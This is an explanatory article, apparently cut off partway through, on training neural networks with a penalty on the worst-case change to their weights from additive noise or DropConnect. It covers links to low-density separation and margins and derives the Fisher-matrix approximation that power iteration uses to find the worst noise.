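# Training neural networks against worst-case changes to their weights: additive noise and DropConnect

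## What does it mean to penalise the worst change in a network's output?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Some methods also disturb the weights during training so that the finished network depends less on any weight's exact value. Most of these methods disturb the weights at random. Zhang and Qi (2020), in *WCP*, instead look for the disturbance that changes the network's predictions most within a fixed size limit, and add the size of that change to the quantity that training minimises. They call this output-change penalty WCP, for worst-case perturbation.

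The perturbations take two forms. An additive perturbation adds a small noise vector to the weights. A DropConnect perturbation sets a chosen fraction of the weights to zero, which cuts those connections, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Predictions, losses and labels

A network with weights $\theta$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f_\theta(x)$. For a classifier, this output is a list of class probabilities, for example 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. An input can end up on the other side of the boundary either because the input changes or because a change in the weights moves the boundary.

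Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A large network can reach a very low loss on its training examples and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. A regulariser is anything added to training to reduce overfitting. It is often an extra term in the loss, and it usually expresses a belief about what good classifiers look like. Here the belief is that a good classifier's predictions should not depend on small details of its weights.

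Cross-entropy also needs labels, which can be expensive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, give the example of medical tasks, where unlabelled data is abundant but a label may require costly machinery and slow analysis by several experts. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Its objectives typically combine an ordinary loss on the labelled examples with one or more terms that don't need labels.

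A term of this sort needs a way to measure how far a prediction has moved. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a reference distribution $p$ with another distribution $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a change to the weights moves the prediction above from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). The divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09. If the change moves the prediction to (0.3, 0.7), so that the predicted class flips to "dog", the divergence is about 0.53. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the prediction stays the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two predictions. Going from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2) gives about 0.10 instead of 0.09.

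### The general objective

Zhang and Qi train the network by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[E_\theta(x,y)\big]+\gamma\,\Omega_\theta, \qquad \Omega_\theta=\max_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_{g(\theta)}(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss on labelled examples, where $y$ is the label. In the penalty $\Omega_\theta$, the function $g$ turns the weights $\theta$ into altered weights $g(\theta)$, and $\ell$ measures how far the altered network's prediction lies from the original one. The set $G$ limits which alterations are allowed. For additive perturbations it contains every noise vector up to a certain length, and for DropConnect perturbations it contains every way of removing a certain fraction of the connections. Without a limit, the maximum would mean little, because a large enough change to the weights can ruin any network's predictions.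 The number $\gamma$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the labelled loss. In the experiments, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\ell$ is the KL divergence, but $\ell$ can be any function that is never negative, is zero when the two predictions agree, and is twice differentiable.

The penalty $\Omega_\theta$ uses no labels. It compares two predictions for the same input, one made with the original weights and one made with the altered weights, and neither has to be correct. Unlabelled examples can therefore contribute to it in the same way as labelled ones. However, the penalty alone cannot produce a useful classifier. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same answer to every input, and cutting its connections changes nothing, so its DropConnect penalty is zero. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised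 Learning*, note that a related method also risks trivial solutions, and add a term that pushes each prediction towards a single class. In the objective above, the labelled loss ties the predictions to real classes.

The position of the maximum matters too. It stands outside the average over inputs, so a single weight change has to serve for all the data. A small invented case shows the effect. Take two images and three allowed weight changes, with these divergences:

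| Weight change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.30, from change B, even though A does more damage to the first image. If each image could have its own worst change, the figure would be 0.45, the average of 0.50 and 0.40. If the change were picked at random, the expected figure would be about 0.19. The penalty therefore reflects weaknesses that many inputs share, and it can leave out a change that is disastrous for one input and harmless for the rest. In practice, examples share a weight change only within a minibatch, not across all the data, because Zhang and Qi update the change on every minibatch, the small group of examples processed in one training step.

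### Random and worst-case disturbance

Random disturbance is much the older practice, and its best-known form is dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives an input $v$ and applies a function $a$, its normal output is $a(Wv)$. With dropout the output becomes $m\star a(Wv)$, where $m$ is a random list of zeros and ones and $\star$ multiplies element by element. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, moved the mask from the units to the individual weights:

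$$r=a\big((M\star W)\,v\big)$$

Each entry of $M$ is one with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so on average a fraction $1-p$ of the connections is removed. The intuition behind both methods is that a network is less able to memorise the training examples through combinations of weights when any of those weights may be missing. We can also view the result as a mixture of a vast number of networks that share their weights, each with some connections removed. There are too many to evaluate at prediction time, so Wan and colleagues approximate the input to each unit with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and average over samples from it.

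DropConnect draws a new mask for every training example, because one random mask for a whole minibatch did not regularise the network enough. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a minibatch of 128 images, the masks would take up 8 gigabytes if stored as 32-bit numbers, so the implementation stores each mask entry as a single bit. Zhang and Qi do share one mask across the batch, but they choose it by estimating which connections the batch depends on most, and cut those. They also fix the number of cut connections in advance, whereas in DropConnect it varies from draw to draw.

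Random DropConnect is still used, partly to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes leaving it on after training, so that repeated passes over one input give different answers. The spread of those answers indicates the uncertainty. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such methods, makes 100 passes per input and drops each weight with probability one half.

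Additive noise on the weights predates dropout. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards (1992) added random noise to every weight during training, in proportion to the weight's size. To a second-order approximation, this adds a term to the average loss that grows with the square of each output's sensitivity to each weight. Random noise therefore already penalises sensitivity implicitly, favouring networks whose outputs depend a little on many weights over networks whose outputs depend heavily on a few. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) similarly found that noise on the inputs or the weights encourages an output that varies smoothly with whichever received the noise.

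Penalising the worst change in a network's output concentrates the penalty on the weight changes that affect the output most. For example, a network might have 1,000 weights but make predictions that depend on only one of them, with the divergence growing as the square of the change in that weight. A noise vector of fixed length and random direction puts, on average, a thousandth of its squared length on that weight, so the expected divergence is a thousandth of the worst one. Real networks have more than one sensitive direction and the gap is smaller, but much of the random noise still falls in directions that barely affect the output. Optimisation theory has long distinguished between stochastic programming, which looks for solutions that do well on average over the possible disturbances, and robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that do well under the worst of them.

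### From random copies to worst-case weights

The output-change penalty descends fairly clearly from *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014). The paper gave a general description of the random methods, in which a noise process produces child networks from a parent network. Dropout is one such process. The paper also proposed penalising disagreement between the parent and its children directly. In one version, the labelled loss applies only to the undisturbed parent, and a separate term measures the average KL divergence between the parent's predictions and those of its children. On handwritten digits with all labels available, this did about as well as dropout, and unlike dropout it could also use unlabelled data. The objective is very close to that of Zhang and Qi, which replaces the average over children with a maximum and takes that maximum outside the average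 over inputs.

Two papers from 2016 simplified the idea and applied it to larger image classifiers. Sajjadi and colleagues passed each training image through the network four or five times and penalised the squared differences between every pair of predictions. The passes differed through random dropout and pooling inside the network and, in some experiments, random cropping or rotation of the image. Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), used two passes with different dropout, which they called the Π-model. Because early predictions are poor, they let the labelled loss dominate at the start and raised the weight of the penalty on differing predictions later.

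By then, researchers were already training networks against worst-case changes to the input. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced random input noise with the small input change that moves the prediction most. Earlier adversarial training needed the correct label to find a damaging input change. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) measures the damage against the network's own current prediction, so it works on unlabelled data. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) is the longer and better-known account. In the same year, Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, applied the worst case inside the network by replacing random dropout masks with masks chosen to do the most damage.

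Both of these methods choose a separate disturbance for each input, and neither changes individual weights. In 2020, Zhang and Qi instead disturbed the weights themselves, using one disturbance for many inputs. They present their method as a complement to VAT, since a network can be fragile in both its weights and its inputs. Yang and colleagues classify it as consistency regularisation, their name for methods that train a network to keep its outputs unchanged under realistic disturbances. The 2025 survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* still lists dropout and weight changes among the standard disturbances for such methods.

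### Three aims under one word

Nearly all of these papers call the networks they want "robust", a word that covers three different aims. The first is accuracy on ordinary images that were not in the training set. The second is stability when the weights change after training, for instance because an analogue chip stores them imprecisely or some connections fail. The third is stability when the inputs change, either through noise or because someone has altered an image to cause a mistake.

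Success at one aim does not guarantee success at the others. If all of a network's weights are zero, altering its inputs or cutting its connections doesn't change its output, but its accuracy is no better than guessing. In An's simulations, weight noise improved performance on new data for a classification problem but not for a regression problem (one where the network predicts a number instead of a class), although in theory it produces smoothness in the weights for both. Input noise helped with both problems.

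Unusually, Murray and Edwards tested all three. They trained small networks to recognise letters and to tell eyes from other parts of a face, using 35 networks for each noise level. Networks trained with weight noise lost less accuracy when the experimenters removed connections at random. They also handled noisy letters better and classified more of the unseen face images correctly, about 75% at the highest level of weight noise against 68% without it. These networks were tiny by present standards, and the experimenters did not look for the connections whose removal would do the most damage.

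Zhang and Qi define a robust model as one that is stable under the worst change to its weights. However, they report only error rates on ordinary test images, measured with the network's weights intact. Their experiments therefore don't show how the trained networks behave when someone damages the weights or tampers with the images.

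## Why does the penalty push decision boundaries away from dense data?

Zhang and Qi expect the output-change penalty to improve accuracy because it discourages the network from placing its decision boundary where data points are dense. A small weight change alters the output most for inputs near the boundary, so the average change is large when many points lie there. We can work this out exactly for a single unit, but the argument is looser for deep networks. The expectation also assumes that the best boundary between classes runs where points are rare, which is false for some data.

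### Outputs change fastest near the boundary

A sigmoid unit is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$f_w(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot x)}$$

The sum $w\cdot x$ is the score. The decision boundary is where the score is zero and the probability is 0.5. A small weight change $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta\cdot x$, and it changes the output by about

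$$f_w(x)\,\big(1-f_w(x)\big)\;\delta\cdot x$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is the slope of the sigmoid curve. It is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.105 at a score of 2 and 0.018 at a score of 4. The same change in score therefore moves the output about 14 times as far for an input on the boundary as for an input with a score of 4.

If we measure the output change by its square, the penalty for an additive perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ is approximately

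$$\Omega_w\approx\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(f_w(x)(1-f_w(x))\big)^2\,(\delta\cdot x)^2\Big]$$

The average squared slope measures how many inputs lie in a strip around the boundary, with closer inputs weighted more heavily. An input with a score of 4 contributes about half a percent as much as one on the boundary. If the density of the data changes little across the strip, the average squared slope is about $p_0/(6\|w\|)$, where $p_0$ is the density on the boundary, measured as the share of inputs per unit of distance across it. A boundary through dense data has a high $p_0$ and so tends to have a high penalty.

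The other factor, $(\delta\cdot x)^2$, depends on how far one shared weight change can move the scores of many inputs at once. If inputs point in similar or opposite directions, the same weight change can have a large effect on all their scores, so their contributions to the penalty add up. If two inputs are at right angles, the weight change that moves one score the most doesn't move the other.

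Luo, Zhu and colleagues explain the success of other consistency methods in the same way in *Smooth Neighbors on Teacher Graphs for Semi-supervised Learning*: predictions for points near the boundary tend to change under disturbance, so these points contribute most to the loss. Miyato and colleagues observed this in virtual adversarial training, which disturbs inputs instead of weights. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After 10 updates, the boundary still ran through the data, and the penalty was high for the points along it. Further training moved the boundary away from those points.

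### Low-density separation

Moving the boundary into a gap helps only if the gap separates the classes. Grandvalet and Bengio point out in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* that unlabelled examples are useless to a classifier unless we assume some relationship between where inputs lie and their classes. Low-density separation is one such assumption. The textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* illustrates it with handwritten digits. An image exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

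The same book shows that low-density separation is equivalent to the cluster assumption, which is that points in the same cluster are likely to share a class. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. A class can still contain several clusters. Images of dogs, for example, may form several separate groups, as long as few of those groups also contain cats.

Before deep learning, researchers usually applied the assumption through the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the largest margin. *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) helped to develop the semi-supervised version, which keeps the boundary away from unlabelled points as well as labelled ones. Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008) give an example with 2 labelled points and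 100 unlabelled ones arranged in two interlocking crescents. The best solution under this criterion follows the gap between the crescents.

A large margin differs slightly from a low density because the margin depends only on the nearest points. In *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis (2015) drew data from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters and deleted a few points to create a narrow artificial gap in the wrong place. They estimated the density by replacing each point with a smooth bump. The boundary of lowest density stayed close to the correct one when the bumps were wide, but moved towards the gap as the bumps narrowed. They also proved that this boundary converges to the one with the largest margin as the bump width shrinks to zero.

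In the sigmoid unit, the strip around the boundary acts as the bump, and its width is proportional to $1/\|w\|$. When the weights are small, the strip is wide and the penalty includes contributions from many points on either side of the boundary. As the weights grow, the strip narrows and the nearest points dominate, so the penalty depends more on accidental gaps in the data.

Finding the sparsest boundary can also take a great deal of data. *Learning Low-Density Separators* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2008) proves that for points on a line, choosing the middle of the largest gap eventually finds the place of lowest density as the sample grows. It also proves that no method can guarantee a rate of learning that holds for every distribution, even on a line, so no fixed number of unlabelled examples is always enough.

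### How weight changes relate to the margin

Zhang and Qi connect their penalty to the large-margin principle. They observe that a classifier with the largest margin is the least likely to change its predictions when its weights change. We can check how far this is true for a linear classifier.

A weight change $\delta$ changes the score of an input $x$ by $\delta\cdot x$. The size of this change is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and it reaches that limit when $\delta$ points along $x$ or directly against it. To bring $x$ to the boundary, the change must cancel the original score. A weight change of length $\epsilon$ can therefore flip the prediction for $x$ only if

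$$|w\cdot x|\le\epsilon\,\|x\|$$

Dividing by $\|x\|$ gives the shortest weight change that brings $x$ to the boundary. The smallest such value over the data is the radius within which no weight change can flip any prediction:

$$r=\min_x\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|x\|},\qquad\text{whereas the margin is}\qquad m=\min_x\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose $w$ has length one and every input has the same length $R$. Then $r=m/R$, so the boundary with the largest margin also tolerates the largest weight change.

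This equivalence does not hold when the inputs have different lengths. If $w=(0,1)$, the boundary is the horizontal axis. The point (10, 1) is at distance 1 from it, and the point (1, 0.5) is at distance 0.5. But a weight change of length 0.10 is enough to move the boundary to the first point, while the second needs a change of 0.45. This is because a weight change rotates the boundary about the origin, which moves it furthest at points far from the origin. Tolerance to weight changes therefore depends on the angle between an input and the boundary. Doubling every pixel value in an image doubles its distance from the boundary but does not change its tolerance.

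Many classifiers also add a number $b$, called the bias, to the score, so the boundary need not pass through the origin. If the noise can change the bias too, the tolerance for each input becomes $|w\cdot x+b|/\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$. The input's length still affects the tolerance, but less for short inputs.

The radius $r$ depends only on the most fragile input, while the output-change penalty averages over all inputs, so the penalty is closer to a measure of density than to a margin.

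### Four points in a plane

Zhang and Qi illustrate the argument with a sigmoid unit, four unlabelled points in a plane and a weight vector of length one. They compute the penalty at every angle of the weight vector, with $\epsilon=0.001$. The penalty is lowest when the boundary is the vertical line $x_1=0$, which runs through the widest gap between the points. It also has a local minimum at the horizontal line $x_2=0$, which runs through a narrower gap.

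Four invented points at $(\pm2,\pm1)$ reproduce this pattern. For the boundary $x_1=0$, the weight vector is (1, 0), every score is 2 or −2, and the slope is 0.105 at all four points. The average of $(\delta\cdot x)^2$ over the points is $4\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$, which is at most $4\epsilon^2$, so the penalty is $0.105^2\times4\epsilon^2$, or about $0.044\epsilon^2$. For $x_2=0$, the scores are 1 or −1, the slope is 0.197, and the penalty is about $0.155\epsilon^2$. A slanted boundary through (2, 1) and (−2, −1) gives a penalty of about $0.172\epsilon^2$. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with every weight doubled, which does not move the boundaries.

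| Boundary | Distance to nearest point | Penalty divided by $\epsilon^2$ | The same with doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 2 | 0.044 | 0.0012 |
| $x_2=0$ | 1 | 0.155 | 0.044 |
| Through two of the points | 0 | 0.172 | 0.157 |

With weights of length one, the ranking is as the argument predicts. As the boundary turns away from $x_1=0$, the penalty rises to a peak of about 0.173 just after the boundary passes the two points, then falls slightly as the boundary approaches $x_2=0$. Without labels, training that started near $x_2=0$ would therefore stay there. Pavlidis and colleagues ran into this problem when they minimised density directly. On a plane with 15 clusters, they started a standard optimiser from 100 random positions, and it often stopped at boundaries that cut through clusters.

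The example also shows that the penalty reflects changes in confidence, not just flipped predictions. At $x_1=0$ the worst weight change is parallel to $w$, so it makes the unit more or less confident without moving the boundary.

The ranking also depends on how we measure the change in output. In their experiments Zhang and Qi use the KL divergence, which for small changes is about $\tfrac12 f(1-f)(\delta\cdot x)^2$. It contains the slope $f(1-f)$ instead of the squared slope, so points on the boundary count for less relative to the others. For the three boundaries in the table, with weights of length one, the widest gap is still clearly the best at 0.210, but the boundary through two of the points (0.387) now does marginally better than $x_2=0$ (0.393), which touches none.

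### Shrinking the penalty without finding a gap

Doubling the weights at $x_1=0$ cuts the penalty about 35-fold, although no prediction changes class. Larger weights move the scores farther from zero, to where the sigmoid is flatter. If $\epsilon$ doubles too, so that the noise grows in proportion to the weights, the penalty still falls about ninefold. A unit stuck at $x_2=0$ could reach a penalty of 0.044 by doubling its weights, exactly the penalty it would reach by moving to the better boundary. Doubling the weights does little for a boundary that passes through data points, because a score of zero stays zero when doubled.

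A large bias can reduce the penalty even further. With the same weights (1, 0) and a bias of 10, all four scores lie between 8 and 12, and the unit assigns every point to the same class with a probability above 0.999. The penalty is less than a millionth of $\epsilon^2$, even if the noise can alter the bias. The boundary has moved to $x_1=-10$, where there are no data. Pavlidis and colleagues rule out such solutions by requiring the boundary to stay within a set number of standard deviations of the data's mean. Ben-David and colleagues consider only boundaries through the origin, as do Zhang and Qi in their four-point example. The objective for deep networks has neither restriction, and it does not fix the length of the weights.

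Labels rule out the constant answer. Suppose (2, 1) is labelled "one" and (−2, 1) is labelled "zero". A unit with the boundary $x_1=0$ and weights of length one has an average cross-entropy of 0.13, while the unit with the large bias has 4.0, because it gives the second point a high probability of being "one". With only a few labels, though, a flexible classifier can still enclose the labelled examples of one class in a small region and assign nearly everything else to the other class. Pavlidis and colleagues keep their limits on the boundary's position even when they have labels, partly to discourage such lopsided solutions.

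Once the labelled points are on the correct side, the labelled loss and the penalty both fall as the weights grow. For example, doubling the weights at $x_1=0$ lowers the cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.02. Something other than the labels therefore has to limit the weights, such as weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. With this limit, the unit can no longer flatten its outputs indefinitely, and finding a wider gap becomes the main way to reduce the penalty further.

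**Entropy minimisation** adds a term that is large when predictions on unlabelled examples are uncertain:

$$H=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k f_\theta(x)_k\ln f_\theta(x)_k\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. With two classes, an input on the boundary contributes 0.69, an input with a score of 2 contributes 0.37, and an input with a score of 4 contributes 0.09. By itself, the term therefore discourages boundaries that pass through the data. It also discourages networks that give every input the same undecided answer, such as the all-zero network, whose DropConnect penalty is zero. It does not discourage a network that confidently gives every input the same class, and it too falls as the weights grow. In Grandvalet and Bengio's account, the term favours a boundary in a sparse region because weight decay keeps the entropy close to the boundary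 from becoming too small.

Entropy minimisation alone can fail badly in a flexible network. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) applied it to two crescents of points, using a network with three hidden layers of 10 units. After 1,000 training steps the network was extremely confident about every point, but its boundary cut through the unlabelled data. Training had enlarged the network's scores and bent the boundary around individual points. Virtual adversarial training and the Π-model, which penalise changes in the output, both produced the correct boundary on the same data. Entropy minimisation complements a consistency penalty because it encourages decisive predictions, while the penalty encourages stable predictions around each point. Zhang and Qi include entropy minimisation for a fair comparison with virtual adversarial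 training, and they measure its effect separately.

### From one unit to a deep network

The four-point example extends to deep networks only by analogy. Zhang and Qi state that minimising the penalty tends to keep the network's decision boundary out of dense areas, but they do not prove this. Several parts of the argument for a single unit do not hold for deep networks.

The score's sensitivity to weight changes depends on its gradient with respect to the weights. In a single unit, that gradient depends only on the input, but in a deep network it also depends on the weights, so training can change it. Consider a chain of two weights, with score $abx$. The worst additive perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the score by about $\epsilon|x|\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so the squared change is about $\epsilon^2x^2(a^2+b^2)$. The factor $a^2+b^2$ is 2 when $a=b=1$ and about 100 when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$,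 although the two networks give identical predictions for every input. Training can therefore lower the penalty by evening out the weights between layers, without moving the boundary.

Unlike a straight boundary, a deep network's boundary can weave between the points of a dense cloud. Luo and colleagues warn that a function may be smooth close to every unlabelled point and still change abruptly in the empty spaces between them. They add a term that pulls together the internal representations of examples that the network assigns to the same class. Even without this term, weight noise might lead to a large penalty for a winding boundary, since such a boundary probably needs finely tuned weights. Zhang and Qi do not test this, and one cannot tell from their error rates where the boundaries run.

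There is also little theory explaining why related methods work. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) noted this about consistency penalties in *MaxMatch*. They derived a bound on the error on new data in terms of the losses on labelled and unlabelled examples, and used it to justify penalising the largest inconsistency among several altered versions of each input. Their result concerns changes to inputs, so it doesn't establish that worst-case weight changes produce decision boundaries in low-density regions.

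Researchers still rely on the low-density argument when they design weight and network disturbances. *Revisiting Network Perturbation for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses it to motivate randomly switching off part of a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The method disturbs only one block of layers at a time, because disturbances that are too strong harm performance. The same concern applies to the output-change penalty, because the calculations above hold for small weight changes, and a large change can also alter predictions far from the boundary.

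### When the classes overlap

Low-density separation needs a sparse region between the classes, and there may not be one. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $-c$ and $c$. The best boundary is at zero, but the combined density dips there only if $c$ is greater than 1. At $c=1$, even the best boundary misclassifies about 16% of examples. If the classes overlap more than that, zero is the densest point on the line, so a penalty on density would push the boundary away from zero and increase the error.

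In more than one dimension, unlabelled data can still help to orient the boundary even when they mislead about its position. Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimisation on two bell-shaped classes in 50 dimensions, with overlaps for which the best possible error ranged from 1% to 20%. When the best possible error is 1%, the density on the correct boundary is about 7% of the density on a boundary at right angles to it that also passes through the centre of the data. This ratio rises to 26% when the best possible error is 5% and to 70% when it is 20%, so the correct orientation becomes harder to detect as the classes overlap more.

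Their results fit this explanation. Averaged over 75 combinations of class overlap and sample size, a sigmoid unit had an error rate of 14.9% when trained on the labelled examples alone, 14.1% with entropy minimisation, and 10.4% when every label was available. Unlabelled examples helped mostly when the classes were well separated.

Clear gaps can also be misleading. In another experiment, Grandvalet and Bengio kept the two clusters but assigned the labels so that the correct boundary ran through the middle of each. A model that treated each cluster as a class got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, but only because they chose the weight of the entropy term by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out labelled examples, and the chosen weight was almost zero. Zhang and Qi fix the weight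 of their penalty at 1, so on data like these they would have to use labelled validation examples to choose a very small perturbation.

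## How is the worst additive weight noise found?

To compute the output-change penalty for additive noise, we need the noise vector of length at most $\epsilon$ that changes the predictions on a minibatch the most. No formula gives this vector for a deep network with millions of weights, so Zhang and Qi approximate the output change by a simpler function that is accurate for small noise. The maximum of that function has a known form and can be estimated with a few extra passes through the network. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) calls the same penalty "local inconsistency" and estimates it in nearly the same way.

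### The gradient at zero noise is zero

Write $c(\delta)$ for the average output change that a noise vector $\delta$ causes:

$$c(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\theta+\delta}(x)\big)\big]$$

A Taylor expansion approximates this function near $\delta=0$ by its value, its slope and its curvature there:

$$c(\delta)\approx c(0)+\nabla c(0)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}S\,\delta$$

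The sensitivity matrix $S$ holds the second derivatives of $c$ at $\delta=0$, with one row and one column for each weight. The other two terms drop out. With no noise the two networks are identical, so $c(0)=0$. And because $c$ is never negative, zero is its minimum, and the slope of a smooth function at its minimum is zero. This leaves

$$c(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}S\,\delta$$

The gradient of the output change is zero at $\delta=0$, so it gives no direction for finding a damaging change to the weights. Methods that raise the loss on the correct label can use the gradient at the original point, and one step along it is a reasonable first guess. Ordinary adversarial training does this for inputs, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does it for weights. Miyato and colleagues had already met the zero-gradient problem in virtual adversarial training (VAT), and Zhang and Qi's solution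 follows theirs closely.

We can find the maximum of $\delta^{\top}S\delta$ from the eigenvectors of $S$, which are the directions that $S$ stretches without turning. If $u$ is an eigenvector, then $Su=\lambda u$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of $S$ are at right angles to each other, and none of the eigenvalues is negative, because $c$ cannot fall below zero. Any noise vector divides its squared length among these directions, and $\delta^{\top}S\delta$ is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. The largest total comes from spending the whole length on the direction $u_{\max}$ with the largest eigenvalue:

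$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,u_{\max},\qquad \Omega_\theta\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$$

For the sigmoid unit with weights (1, 0) and the four points at $(\pm2,\pm1)$, the KL divergence gives $S = 0.105\,\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, where $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ is the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue of $S$ is 0.42, and multiplying half of it by $\epsilon^2$ gives the penalty of $0.21\epsilon^2$ calculated earlier.

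The approximation gives $\delta$ and $-\delta$ the same divergence, which is nearly right for small noise but not for larger noise. If the noise in this example is half as long as the weight vector, the approximate divergence is 0.052 for either sign, but the true divergence is 0.041 when the noise lengthens the weights and 0.067 when it shortens them. If the noise is as long as the weight vector, the approximate divergence is 0.21 and the true values are 0.13 and 0.33, respectively. An implementation could try both signs with one more forward pass, but the published algorithms keep whichever sign the random start leads to.

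### What the sensitivity matrix contains

The entries of $S$ depend on how we measure the change in output. With the squared difference, a small weight change moves the output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. It has one row per class and one column per weight. The squared length of $J\delta$ is $\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta$, so

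$$S=2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J^{\top}J\big]$$

The diagonal entries measure how strongly each weight affects the outputs by itself. The off-diagonal entries are large when two weights affect the same outputs on the same images. Changing two such weights together can produce a larger squared change in the outputs than the sum of their separate squared changes. If each moves an output by 0.1, the two together move it by 0.2, and the squared change is 0.04 instead of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Because the worst noise depends on these combinations, we cannot find it by ranking the weights one at a time.

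With the KL divergence, $S$ is the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure in statistics of how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a short derivation. For a single input, let $p_i(\theta)$ be the probability of class $i$, and let $\theta'$ be the altered weights. The divergence is

$$\sum_i p_i(\theta)\ln p_i(\theta)-\sum_i p_i(\theta)\ln p_i(\theta')$$

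Only the second sum depends on $\theta'$. Its gradient at $\theta'=\theta$ is $\sum_i\nabla p_i$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Differentiating again and averaging over the inputs gives

$$S=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i p_i\,\nabla^2\ln p_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(\nabla\ln p_i)(\nabla\ln p_i)^{\top}\Big]$$

The probabilities in this formula are the network's own predictions, so the matrix needs no labels. Some optimisation methods use a similar matrix built from the true labels, called the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) confirms that only the matrix without labels is exactly the second derivative of the KL divergence.

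Kim and colleagues also write the matrix in terms of the scores $z$ that the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[J_z^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J_z\Big]$$

Here $J_z$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. The middle matrix depends only on the predicted probabilities and shrinks as the network becomes more certain, so images near the decision boundary contribute most. The same is true for the sigmoid unit, where the formula reduces to the average of $f(1-f)\,xx^{\top}$.

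The same matrix also approximates the curvature of the labelled loss when the network fits its labelled examples almost perfectly. If the output-change penalty on those examples is small, the loss should then be fairly flat around the network's weights. This link holds only for data used to compute both the penalty and the loss, and a penalty on unlabelled images also covers inputs that the labelled loss does not include.

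### Power iteration

Computing the eigenvectors of $S$ directly is out of the question. The convolutional network in Zhang and Qi's experiments has about 3.1 million weights, going by the layer sizes that Miyato and colleagues list for it. Its sensitivity matrix would have almost ten trillion entries. Power iteration finds the top eigenvector without storing the matrix. It starts from a random direction $d$ of length one and repeats

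$$d\leftarrow\frac{Sd}{\|Sd\|}$$

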